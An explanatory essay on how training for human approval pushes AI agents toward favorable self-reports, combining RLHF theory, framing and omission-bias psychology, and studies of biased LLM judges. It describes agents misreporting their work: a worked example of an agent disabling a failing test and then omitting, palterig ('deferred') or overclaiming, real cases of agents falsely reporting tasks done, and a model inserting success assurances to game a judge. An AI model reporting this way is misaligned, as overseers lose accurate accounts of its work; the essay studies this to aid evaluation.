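# How AI systems trained for human approval come to describe their own conduct favorably

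## How an AI system's report on its own work comes to be graded

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard stage in making language models useful, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Many language models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, editing files and running commands, and finish with a written message about what they did. A person, or a model that imitates people's ratings, then grades the result. When the grade depends largely on the message, training for higher grades can improve the work or only the message, and it is impossible to tell which from the grade alone.

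### From comparisons to a training score

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, starts the procedure from a language model that can already follow instructions. The developers give this model a prompt and sample two outputs from it, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A person reads both and marks the better one. The developers repeat this over many prompts and then train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. The reward model gives every output a score, and the gap between two scores fixes the prediction. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the rule in its usual form:

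$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the outputs, $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each output has a 50% chance of being picked. If the first output scores one point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. The formula doesn't include the person's reason for choosing, so a sound repair or a reassuring sentence raises $r$ if it makes a person more likely to pick the output that contains it.

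In the last step, the developers train the language model itself, now called the "policy" (a rule for choosing outputs), against these scores. The policy generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty for drifting away from the original model limits how far the policy can be optimized for the score, which Lambert describes as "at best a proxy objective". A statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), explains that some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. These methods still use choices between outputs as the evidence of what people want.

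Lambert notes that RLHF scores whole responses, whereas the earlier stage of instruction tuning works one piece of text at a time. So if a response contains both work and a description of that work, a single score covers both.

### True quality, human rating and training score

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities that are easily confused under the word "reward". True quality, $R^*$, is what the developers want, such as a correct program. The human rating, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the evaluation a person gives in practice, usually alone and with little time. The training score, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the number the policy learns from, usually the output of a reward model.

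Human ratings depart from true quality because people take shortcuts. They overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that sound assertive, flatter them or run long. Some of these misjudgments are random, and more ratings would mostly average them out. But if most raters give slightly too much credit to confident messages, collecting more comparisons only teaches the reward model to copy that bias more exactly. Even a tireless expert will misjudge work they can only partly see, a condition researchers call partial observability.

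The training score differs from the human rating because it is the reward model's estimate. Asking a person about every output during training would cost too much, so the developers fit the reward model to a limited sample of human choices and use it to score other outputs. The model learns the weaknesses in the raters' judgment and adds errors of its own. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists both labeler biases and reward-model errors among the things RLHF can amplify.

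The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how each quantity can be measured. $R^*$ was whether a program passed every test in a benchmark, which averaged 34 tests per problem. $R^{\text{human}}$ was whether a student with programming experience, given ten minutes, judged the program correct. $R^{\text{train}}$ was whether the program passed just the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program. $R^{\text{train}}$ correlated with people's ratings at 0.59, almost as well as different people's ratings correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with people's ratings less well, at 0.49. A training score can therefore track human judgment closely while measuring the work itself less well. In these experiments, training raised approval with little or no gain in correctness.

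If a policy exploits a flaw that only the reward model has, people can look at the odd results and reject them. But when the raters share the flaw, their ratings rise along with the reward model's score, and a developer who compares the two sees nothing wrong.

### Conduct and report

An agent's conduct is what it did, as its actions and their results show. Its report is its own account of that conduct, usually the final message. The distinction hardly matters for a short factual answer, because the evaluator can see the whole answer. But after an agent has run two hundred commands, the evaluator must choose between reading the record of those commands and reading the final message.

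Most people read an AI agent's report rather than the full record of its work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) write in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers hand off a task and come back to a report, and that an agent that later resumes the task depends on the same kind of account. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much information reaches a reader this way. They drew 4,799 questions from the records of 37 coding tasks, about such things as failed attempts, decisions and remaining risks, and put them to a language model. The model scored 92.7% with the full record and 52.0% with only the agent's accumulated reports. Some gap is expected, since a summary is supposed to leave things out, but the gap was still about 36 points on a sample of questions that two other models had both labeled relevant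 to a supervisor.

One of their cases shows what a report can leave out. An agent working on Django, a framework for building websites, found that under certain settings a password change could cause a server error on the user's other devices. Its reports did not convey this, so someone reading only the reports had no reason to ask about it, though it could be found in the record of the agent's work.

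Reports can also be wrong when the agent has done real work. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded to a different branch from the one the developer's request tracked, so it had not made the requested delivery. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result came from an older version of the program. The tests and the health check were genuine and made the reports more believable, but they did not support what the agents claimed.

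An agent can also fail at a task and report the failure accurately. Doing a task well and reporting on it accurately are separate achievements, so an evaluator who credits a stated success without checking the record rewards the claim itself. Yang and colleagues give the example of Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates what software tools would return to an agent. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. These assurances raised its scores from a judging model but did not make the predictions more accurate.

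Developers can replace some of this judgment with automatic checks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Lambert lists alongside RLHF in current training, a program checks the model's answers to determine the reward. A program can count how many tests pass, but it is harder to check whether a paragraph about those tests is accurate. Yang and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that current rewards may favor correct code and messages saying the task is complete over faithful reporting.

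### Ten failing tests, five reports

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair ten failing software tests, each a small program that checks one behavior of a larger one. The agent fixes the faults behind seven of them. It tries two more and fails. It switches the remaining test off, so that the test no longer runs and no longer shows up as a failure, although the fault is still there. That is the conduct, and it stays the same whatever the agent writes next. Here are five reports it could write:

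- **Plain:** "Two of the ten tests still fail. I switched off a third without fixing the fault, so it no longer runs. The other seven pass."
- **Gain:** "Seven of ten repaired, up from none. Two still fail, and I switched one off without fixing the fault, so it no longer runs."
- **Deferred:** "Seven tests pass, two still fail and one is deferred."
- **Failures last:** a paragraph on each of the seven repairs and then, at the very bottom, the plain report's sentences about the two failures and the switched-off test.
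- **Left out:** "I repaired seven tests. Two still fail."

A developer who reads the gain report or the failures-last report to the end learns the same facts as from the plain report. If evaluators rate either one higher than the plain report, the difference is a framing effect, meaning that the wording, labels or order changed their judgment.

*Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, a study of framing, proposes that two descriptions of the same facts are equivalent only if a listener can draw no relevant inference from the speaker's choice between them. People tend to describe a situation by whatever has increased from its starting point, so a listener can infer from "seven repaired" that the number of passing tests has gone up. In this example the inference is correct, since all ten tests were failing at the start. An evaluator who draws it is not necessarily making a mistake.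 But if training has made the agent lead with a success however the task went, its choice of wording carries no information about the work, and an evaluator who still draws an inference from that choice is mistaken.

The report that calls the test "deferred" is different because the word obscures a fact. A developer might take it to mean that someone will look at the test later and that the test still checks the program in the meantime. The word is defensible, though still misleading, if the agent left a note asking for a later repair, but it is nearly false if no one plans to return to the test.

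*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to mislead. Its example is a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate, Claire, among more than 100 applicants, but wants her to believe that she has rivals. Telling her that three other people could have the job would be a false statement. Telling her that more than 100 people applied and that the ten strongest got interviews would be paltering, since both statements are true. If Claire remarks that there must be many other qualified candidates and the recruiter says nothing, that is a lie by omission.

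The same distinctions apply to the ten tests. The report that leaves out the switched-off test is an omission, because every sentence in it is true. A developer who remembers that there were ten tests might add seven and two and ask about the missing one. "The test suite now shows only two failures" would be a purer case of paltering than "deferred". It is true, because a test that does not run cannot fail, but it suggests that eight tests pass. "I repaired eight tests" would be a false statement and also an overclaim, a report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do.

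Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, apply a similar division to agents that had to review a set of files. They use the recorded tool calls to establish which files the agent opened, then compare that list with its report. When the agent missed files, they call the report an admission if it disclosed the gap, an omission if it kept silent, and an overclaim if it claimed the agent had read everything. Most reports on incomplete reviews were omissions or overclaims. The scheme has no separate category for paltering, so a report carefully worded to be true but misleading would count as an omission. The omission count can therefore mix silence with more active ways of misleading.

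### Misleading without meaning to

Talk of recruiters and lies suggests a motive, and definitions of lying and deception often include one. *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, a conceptual map for ethics, describes deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, and proposes distinguishing it from misleading. "Misleading" is the safer word for AI systems. Smyth and colleagues compare only a record and a report, so they need no view about intention.

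Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, offer a middle position. They borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's notion of bullshit, meaning speech that is indifferent to whether it is true, and turn it into a measurement. For a set of statements they record the probability $p$ that a model internally assigns to each one being true, and whether the model asserts it ($y = 1$) or denies it ($y = 0$). Their index is one minus the absolute correlation between the two:

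$$BI = 1 - |r_{pb}(p, y)|$$

The index is near zero for a model whose claims follow its beliefs, and also for a consistent liar, whose claims are the reverse of its beliefs. A score near one means that the model's claims have little connection with its beliefs. A model can score high without aiming to make anyone believe something false, although Liang and colleagues do write about a model's "effective intent", meaning the outcomes it prioritizes.

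RLHF can produce misleading reports without any aim to mislead. The agent with the ten tests may sometimes write the plain report and sometimes, by chance, the one that says "deferred". Raters who have not opened the test files pick the "deferred" version slightly more often because it sounds tidier. The reward model learns to predict that preference, and the policy comes to write "deferred" more often, even though the raters chose honestly and the developers wanted accurate reports. Wen and colleagues call the misleading behavior in their own experiments "unintended" in the sense that the developers did not ask for it. Some systems may also come to represent what the evaluator believes and take it into account when writing, but the higher rating for "deferred" does not establish whether they do.

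## How wording, order and outcome change people's judgment of the same act

The example of the ten failing tests relied on raters slightly preferring one word to another for the same facts. Psychologists have studied preferences like this for more than forty years. They usually give people a short story about a decision, change one feature that should make no difference, and compare the answers. The stories are about epidemics, runaway trains and heart surgery, so the effects may be larger or smaller when someone grades an agent's final message. But the experiments show which features of an account people respond to, and the writer of a report controls most of them.

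### Gains and losses

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that Program A would save 200 people for certain, while Program B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose Program A. A second group read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under Program A, 400 people would die, while Program B had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose Program B.

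Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a starting point set by the wording. People who read "saved" compare the outcome with everyone dying, so they see 200 survivors as a gain, and people tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains. Those who read "die" compare it with nobody dying, so they see 400 deaths as a loss, which people will take risks to avoid.

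*All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) distinguishes three kinds of framing. The disease problem is an example of the first, risky-choice framing, in which people choose between gambles. In attribute framing, people rate something after reading about either the good or the bad side of one of its properties, such as ground beef labeled 75% lean or 25% fat. In goal framing, a message stresses either the benefit of doing something or the disadvantage of not doing it, and the researcher measures how well the message persuades. Attribute framing is the closest match for an agent's report on finished work. Readers of such a report seldom have to choose between gambles, and "seven of ten tests repaired" differs from "three of ten tests not repaired" in the same way as the two beef labels differ.

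It also seems to be one of the more dependable kinds. Researchers later tested all three kinds of problem on 102 people, giving each person both versions a week apart. They found reliable effects for attribute and risky-choice framing but not for goal framing. Because each person answered both versions, the effects can't be due to different tastes between two groups.

### Order and expertise

Trained evaluators might be less swayed by wording, and philosophers have argued this about themselves. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, the "expertise defense" holds that evidence of unstable judgments came almost entirely from laypeople, so nobody could assume that it applied to professionals. Philosophers are a good group to test because they are trained in argument and many already know the standard dilemmas.

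*Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) reports that changing the order of moral dilemmas changed the judgments of philosophers, other academics and people outside universities by similar amounts. A follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had them in other subjects.

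In one dilemma, a person diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. In harsher versions, the person saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path or dropping someone there through a trapdoor. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The average rating for diverting the boxcar was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed a harsher case. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the same act went from slightly good to slightly bad because of what people had read before it. The average rating for pushing the hiker changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second.

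The participants also faced two choices modeled on the disease problem, one worded in lives saved and the other in deaths. On the first choice they saw, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when it was worded in deaths and 32% when it was worded in lives saved, compared with 83% and 43% of the other academics. On the second choice, participants' answers moved toward those typical of the wording they had seen first.

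To try to reduce these effects, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to reflect, to think of other ways of describing each case, and to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These people took about twice as long over the boxcar dilemmas, but order and wording influenced them just as much. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or among those who said they already had a stable opinion. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% gave the two boxcar cases the same rating in one order and 56% did in the other. This gap was larger than among the other philosophers, but there were only 99 such professors, so its larger size may be due to chance.

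The psychologist David Mandel has argued that switching between the programs is sometimes reasonable. People may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", which would make the two versions describe different prospects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second choice as on the first, and it did not. They also think experts would know that the numbers are meant to be exact. They leave open the possibility that some other reading could make the answers rational.

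It is less clear that order affects the general rules people apply. One such rule, the doctrine of double effect, holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed it after seeing cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. In the 2015 study, the figures were 59% and 62%, which is no detectable difference.

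The boxcar result suggests one reason to put good news at the top of a report. People who had just condemned one act judged the next one more harshly, as if to stay consistent. Similarly, an evaluator who has just approved of seven repairs might judge the switched-off test more gently. This is only an analogy, since the participants judged separate acts and not parts of one account.

### Harm by action and harm by omission

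In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) studied a case about a misleading report. Ellen sees Lyle, who lives in her town, cause a car accident, and she doesn't want him punished. In one ending she tells the police that the other driver, Peter, failed to stop. In another she says nothing. Either way the police charge Peter, and Ellen wants the same thing. Fifty-seven students rated Ellen's morality from 0 (not immoral) down to −100. They saw the endings side by side and justified each answer in writing.

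Of the 57 students, 39 (68%) rated the silence as less bad than the lie, and none rated it as worse. In a second story, a tennis player either recommends a salad dressing that will make his opponent ill or says nothing as his opponent orders it. In this case, 37 students (65%) judged the player less harshly for keeping quiet. Among the students who distinguished silence from action, the average gap between the two ratings was about 28 points.

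People often have good reason to treat silence more leniently, because someone who says nothing may not have known or may not have meant any harm. Spranca and colleagues tested this with 36 more people. In the new version, Ellen is about to lie when she hears one police officer tell another that Peter failed to stop, so she has no need to speak. Of the 35 people who thought Ellen's or the tennis player's intentions were the same in both endings, 12 still judged the action more harshly in at least one story. That share is much smaller than before, but the new stories also differed in other ways. In a later replication with 313 people, each of whom saw only one version, participants again rated harm done by action as more immoral.

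Several students condemned lying but did not count deliberately misleading someone by silence as lying. Others said that the tennis player who kept quiet had done less to cause the illness, since the opponent chose the dressing himself. Of the 26 students who judged the tennis endings differently and explained why clearly, 22 gave this kind of reason.

So an evaluator who later discovers the switched-off test will probably judge "I repaired seven tests. Two still fail" less harshly than "I repaired eight tests". If graders penalize overclaims more than omissions, an agent that wants to hide a gap does better to say nothing about it, even if they might discover it.

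A writer can also make an action sound like an omission. The agent switched the test off, but "One test remains unrepaired", which is also true, makes it sound as if the agent merely failed to do something. "The old test framework caused problems with one test" adds another cause, and the students' reasoning suggests that people may then blame the agent less. Spranca and colleagues did not test this directly, because their endings described different behavior rather than the same behavior in different words.

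### Knowing how it turned out

Readers of a report usually learn whether the work succeeded, and this changes how they judge the decisions behind it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. The physician has the same information in both versions, so the decision is just as good in one as in the other.

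Baron and Hershey had 20 students rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The same decisions averaged 0.70 points higher when they turned out well than when they turned out badly. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings were also higher when the outcomes were good.

The size of the effect was uncertain because there were only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online and showed each person a single version, so nobody could remember an earlier answer and repeat it. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient himself made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Cohen's $d$, the difference between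 two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings, was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, both large by the usual standards of psychology. Most of these participants, unlike Baron and Hershey's students, thought the outcome should count. Only 44 said it should not, and even they rated the successful decision higher.

Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is fair evidence about a decision when the decision maker knew things that the judge does not, so they told their participants everything relevant. The reader of an agent's report usually knows less than the agent did, so it is sensible to think better of the agent if the tests pass. But the reader often learns the outcome from the agent too. If the agent switches off a failing test and then writes that no other failures remain, a reader who reasonably judges it by the outcome is relying on a result that the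 agent has made look better than it is.

People also judge a choice by what the rejected option would have produced. In another experiment by Baron and Hershey, a man takes a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300, then learns what the gamble would have paid. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 15.1 on average if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. The participants knew that chance alone decided the gamble, so neither result was evidence of how well he had chosen. An agent can produce a similar comparison by writing that a full rewrite would have broken the login page. This claim makes a small patch look wise, and an evaluator can rarely check it because nobody tried the rewrite.

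Experience may help more here than it did with the philosophers. Aiyer and colleagues cite work suggesting that senior medical staff show less outcome bias. They also cite work in which people relied less on outcomes after researchers drew their attention to the decision maker's intentions.

### Disappointing trials and confident answers

The psychologists who wrote the accounts in all these experiments had no stake in how the characters came across. Medical research is a closer parallel to an agent that reports on its own work, because the researchers who run a trial also write the article's abstract and often have reason to want the treatment to look successful. Wording that makes a treatment seem more beneficial than the results show is usually called "spin".

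In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of spin with abstracts from cancer trials. None of the trials had a statistically significant result on its main measure, so none had shown what it set out to show. The researchers randomly gave each of 300 clinicians an abstract with spin or one without. These clinicians were well informed and included trial investigators, reviewers and people who had published trials, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*.

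On a ten-point scale, the clinicians who read spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on average. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. The same clinicians rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous and were more interested in reading the full article, by 0.77 points. Apparently they were more suspicious of the study but still thought better of the treatment. Reading the full article could have corrected that opinion. An evaluator with a queue of agent reports and ten minutes for each has less chance to read further.

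Later trials found bigger effects on less expert readers. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, Boutron had patients and caregivers read news stories about drug studies, with or without spin, and rate the treatment's benefit. The average rating was 7.5 with spin and 5.8 without for research that had not yet reached human patients, 7.6 and 5.8 for early trials without random assignment, and 7.2 and 4.9 for large randomized trials. These differences are two to three times the 0.71 difference among clinicians, though news stories and abstracts are too different for an exact comparison. All four trials found an effect in the same direction, but Boutron worked on all of them, so a trial by an unconnected group would be a useful check.

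People who rate AI-written text also respond to its tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and asked paid raters to mark the errors. The researchers then compared these marks with their own more careful annotation. The raters missed some factual errors, and were more likely to miss them when the answer sounded assertive.

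If a confident tone makes raters miss mistakes, the error count will favor confident answers just as the overall rating does, and asking raters to look for errors will only partly correct the bias. If raters merely like the tone, they might still record the mistakes correctly, and developers could then use the error count instead of the overall rating.

### How much of a judgment depends on wording

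Famous experiments tend to have striking results, so they are a poor guide to the typical size of an effect. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) pooled 109 published articles in which researchers described moral choices by either their good or their bad consequences. Across experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average effect was $d = 0.50$. The estimate fell to $d = 0.22$ after a correction for journals being more likely to publish experiments that find an effect.

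Suppose we pick at random one person who read the favorable wording and one who read the unfavorable wording. If the wording had no effect, the first would give the higher rating 50% of the time. If ratings follow a bell curve, $d = 0.22$ raises this to about 56% and $d = 0.50$ to about 64%. Aiyer and colleagues found an outcome effect of $d = 1.10$ for the physician, which corresponds to about 78%. Wording therefore typically has a modest effect, and knowing the outcome can have a much larger one.

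Philosophers disagree about what such effects mean for the reliability of moral judgment. McDonald and colleagues note that some people take them as a reason to doubt that moral judgments can be self-evident or justified in themselves. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote their meta-analysis, has long argued this way. Whether an act is wrong does not depend on how someone describes it or which case came before, so if people's intuitions do depend on these things, some of those intuitions must be mistaken. Before trusting an intuition, a person therefore needs some further reason to think that it isn't one of the distorted ones.

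Joanna Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable?*, replies that a framing effect can be real and still leave most judgments unchanged. If 60% of people approve of an act under one wording and 40% under another, the wording need only have changed the answers of a fifth of them. She argues that reliability should be judged by how likely a given intuition is to change with the framing, and the experiments suggest that most do not.

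The corrected estimate of $d = 0.22$ fits her view well. The philosophers' answers to the disease problem fit it less well, because the gap between 79% and 32% means that wording decided the answer for at least 47% of them. Sinnott-Armstrong can also point out that people seem unable to tell which of their judgments are fragile, since the answers of philosophers who reported stable opinions shifted as much as everyone else's. A person can therefore have mostly sound judgments and still not know whether to trust a particular one.

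Demaree-Cotton's reply is about how often a typical change of wording changes a judgment, based on wordings that researchers wrote in advance to test an idea. Training on human approval favors wordings that earn higher ratings, so the average may understate their effect on evaluators. The policy can also learn which parts of its conduct to reword. People's views of pushing the hiker barely changed, but their judgment of diverting the boxcar went from good to bad. Switching off a test with a plausible excuse looks more like the boxcar case.

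## How wording changes the verdicts of language models used as evaluators

People cannot read everything that AI systems write, so language models now do much of the grading. Besides reward models, developers use "LLM judges", general-purpose language models that read a question, one or more answers and grading instructions, and write a verdict. According to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), such judges score outputs for training, moderate content, decide whether a draft needs more work and settle disagreements between agents. They are also cheap. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), five current models cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand judgments.

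Wording can sway a model judge as it sways people, for two reasons. Its developers have usually trained it on human ratings, so it may share the raters' biases. It also usually reads the same final message a person would. If that message doesn't mention that the agent switched off a test, neither the judge nor the person can mark the agent down for it. Training can also give a judge biases that people don't have.

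### Order, length, tone and credentials

Lukassen and colleagues showed pairs of answers, one better than the other, to five language models from 2026 and two from 2024. They then changed something that should not affect the verdict and counted how many verdicts changed. They also sent each original prompt twice to measure and subtract the changes that happen by chance. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance for the two older models, but at most 6 for the 2026 models. Researchers described this preference for an answer's position as early as 2023, and it has almost disappeared from newer models.

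The evidence on length is less consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no preference for longer answers in 21 judges, roughly a tenth of the effects reported in studies from around 2023, though it cautions that this result comes from one set of questions and one way of measuring. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Gemini Pro, Flash and Llama preferred answers with added filler, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude preferred the shorter versions (−0.12), and GPT-4o showed almost no preference (−0.04). In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five 2026 models penalized it, even when the padded answer was better. The report on the ten tests that puts failures last and gives each repair a paragraph might therefore score higher with one judge and lower with another.

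Confident wording matters more for honest reporting, because an agent unsure of its work has to hedge to say so. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had models act as hiring evaluators and gave them interview answers with the same technical content, some confident and some hedged. Llama 70B rated seven of eleven confident answers as showing at least basic understanding and described five as showing exceptional competence or deep understanding. It did not find clear understanding in any hedged answer. The sample is small, but people have a similar weakness. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants relied too much on strongly worded answers in every language tested. A person or a model may therefore rate a report that reads "I think the fix covers every case, but I only tried two" lower than one that reads "The fix covers every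 case".

Judges also react to emotional tone, and the newer ones are no less sensitive to it. Lukassen and colleagues give the clearest figures for typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. When the better answer was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical model of this kind chose it 42% of the time, down from 99%. The 2026 language models were also biased in this test. The rewriting may have made the answers less clear too, so tone may not explain the whole drop.

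A label saying who wrote an answer can change a judge's verdict without being mentioned in its explanation. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 18% toward answers labeled as written by an expert over answers of unknown origin, and by 7% toward answers labeled as written by a human. The judges' written reasons almost never mentioned these labels. Two models mentioned the dates on the answers, but the dates still shifted their verdicts by 37% and 32%. A developer who checks for bias by reading a judge's reasons will therefore miss most of this bias. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found the same ranking of labels, with experts first, then humans, language models and unknown authors.

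GPT-4o dates from 2024, and some appeals of this sort no longer work on newer models. Lukassen and colleagues tested five language models from 2026 and found none biased toward answers that carried a famous model's name or that a majority of people supposedly preferred. Invented citations made the models less likely to choose an answer. The typed decision models reacted the same way. A typical one chose the better answer 66% of the time when neither answer had a citation, 41% when the better answer had an invented one, and 81% when the worse answer did. If a test had put citations only on the worse answers, this aversion would have looked like good judgment. Distrust of a fake source may be sensible, and Lukassen and colleagues say that only a test with real citations could settle whether this is a bias.

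Counting changed verdicts can also miss effects that matter in training. On 19% to 24% of the prompts in four of the tests (order, emotional tone, citations and claimed majorities), a typical typed decision model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10. As Lukassen and colleagues point out, this matters if the probability serves as a reward, because a wording can then raise or lower the policy's reward without changing any verdict.

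### Judging conduct

Most of these experiments compared answers to questions, whereas the reader of an agent's report has to judge what the agent did. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) comes closer to that task. It used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each post in several ways, and four others, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged who was at fault. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict.

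Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. That is about what chance would produce, since 4% to 13% of verdicts changed when the models judged the same post again. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%, though the retellings also dropped the forum's vocabulary, so the new point of view may not account for the whole effect. Adding an open self-defense, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", often led the models to blame the narrator more. Training an agent against judges like these would probably discourage it from defending itself openly, but could still favor a more flattering way of telling the story.

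In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1). Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, that required weighing costs and benefits against moral rules. The other nine set self-interest against the common good. In the 13 moral dilemmas, the models favored inaction more strongly than people did. This is a version of the omission bias that led students to judge Ellen's silence less harshly than her lie.

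The preference for inaction also appeared in questions about helping others, such as whether to quit a job you hate but that does a lot of good. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

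Cheung and colleagues also found that most of the models had a bias toward answering "no" that people did not share. Their advice could therefore reverse when the same choice was put as the opposite question. On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, 404 Media reports that this bias was between 9.8 and 33.7 percentage points in the four models, compared with 4.6 points in people.

The researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version trained to be a chatbot had both biases, while the version without that extra training and one trained on data from psychology experiments did not. Maier concludes that asking people to rate a model's answers isn't enough to find such biases. A rater who sees one answer at a time may find each one reasonable and not notice that they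 contradict each other. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that training for approval can produce biases that the people giving the approval do not have.

A judge with a strong omission bias might be even more lenient than a person toward the report that leaves out the switched-off test. This is a guess, because Cheung and colleagues asked the models to make decisions and give advice, not to grade reports.

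The four models are now old, but newer models have the problem too. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten newer models, with 20 dilemmas and various amounts of reasoning. In a yes-or-no question, a model may be biased toward a word, toward the option printed first or last, or toward agreeing with whatever the question proposes. Huang varied these factors separately, measured each bias on a scale where 1 is the maximum, and found at least one bias in every model.

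Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest apparent bias, 0.91. Of this, 0.70 was a pull toward the word "no" and 0.21 a pull toward the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased when Huang compared "do you approve?" with "do you oppose?". But when neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes" and "no", it showed a pull of 0.42 toward agreeing with the question. If a model like this graded an agent by choosing between A and B, it might lean toward agreeing that the agent had finished its task when asked if it had, and toward agreeing that it had not when asked the opposite.

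Verdicts on close cases are the easiest to change. Huang found that the effects of wording nearly vanished on dilemmas where a model had a firm view and were largest where it was almost undecided. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found the most changes in morally ambiguous stories. In most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, typed decision models reversed 30% of the verdicts they had given with less than 60% confidence but only 3% of those above 90%. The exceptions were emotional tone and citations on the better answer, which changed confident verdicts too. People's judgments of the boxcar and the hiker followed the same general pattern.

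### Reviewers of agents' work

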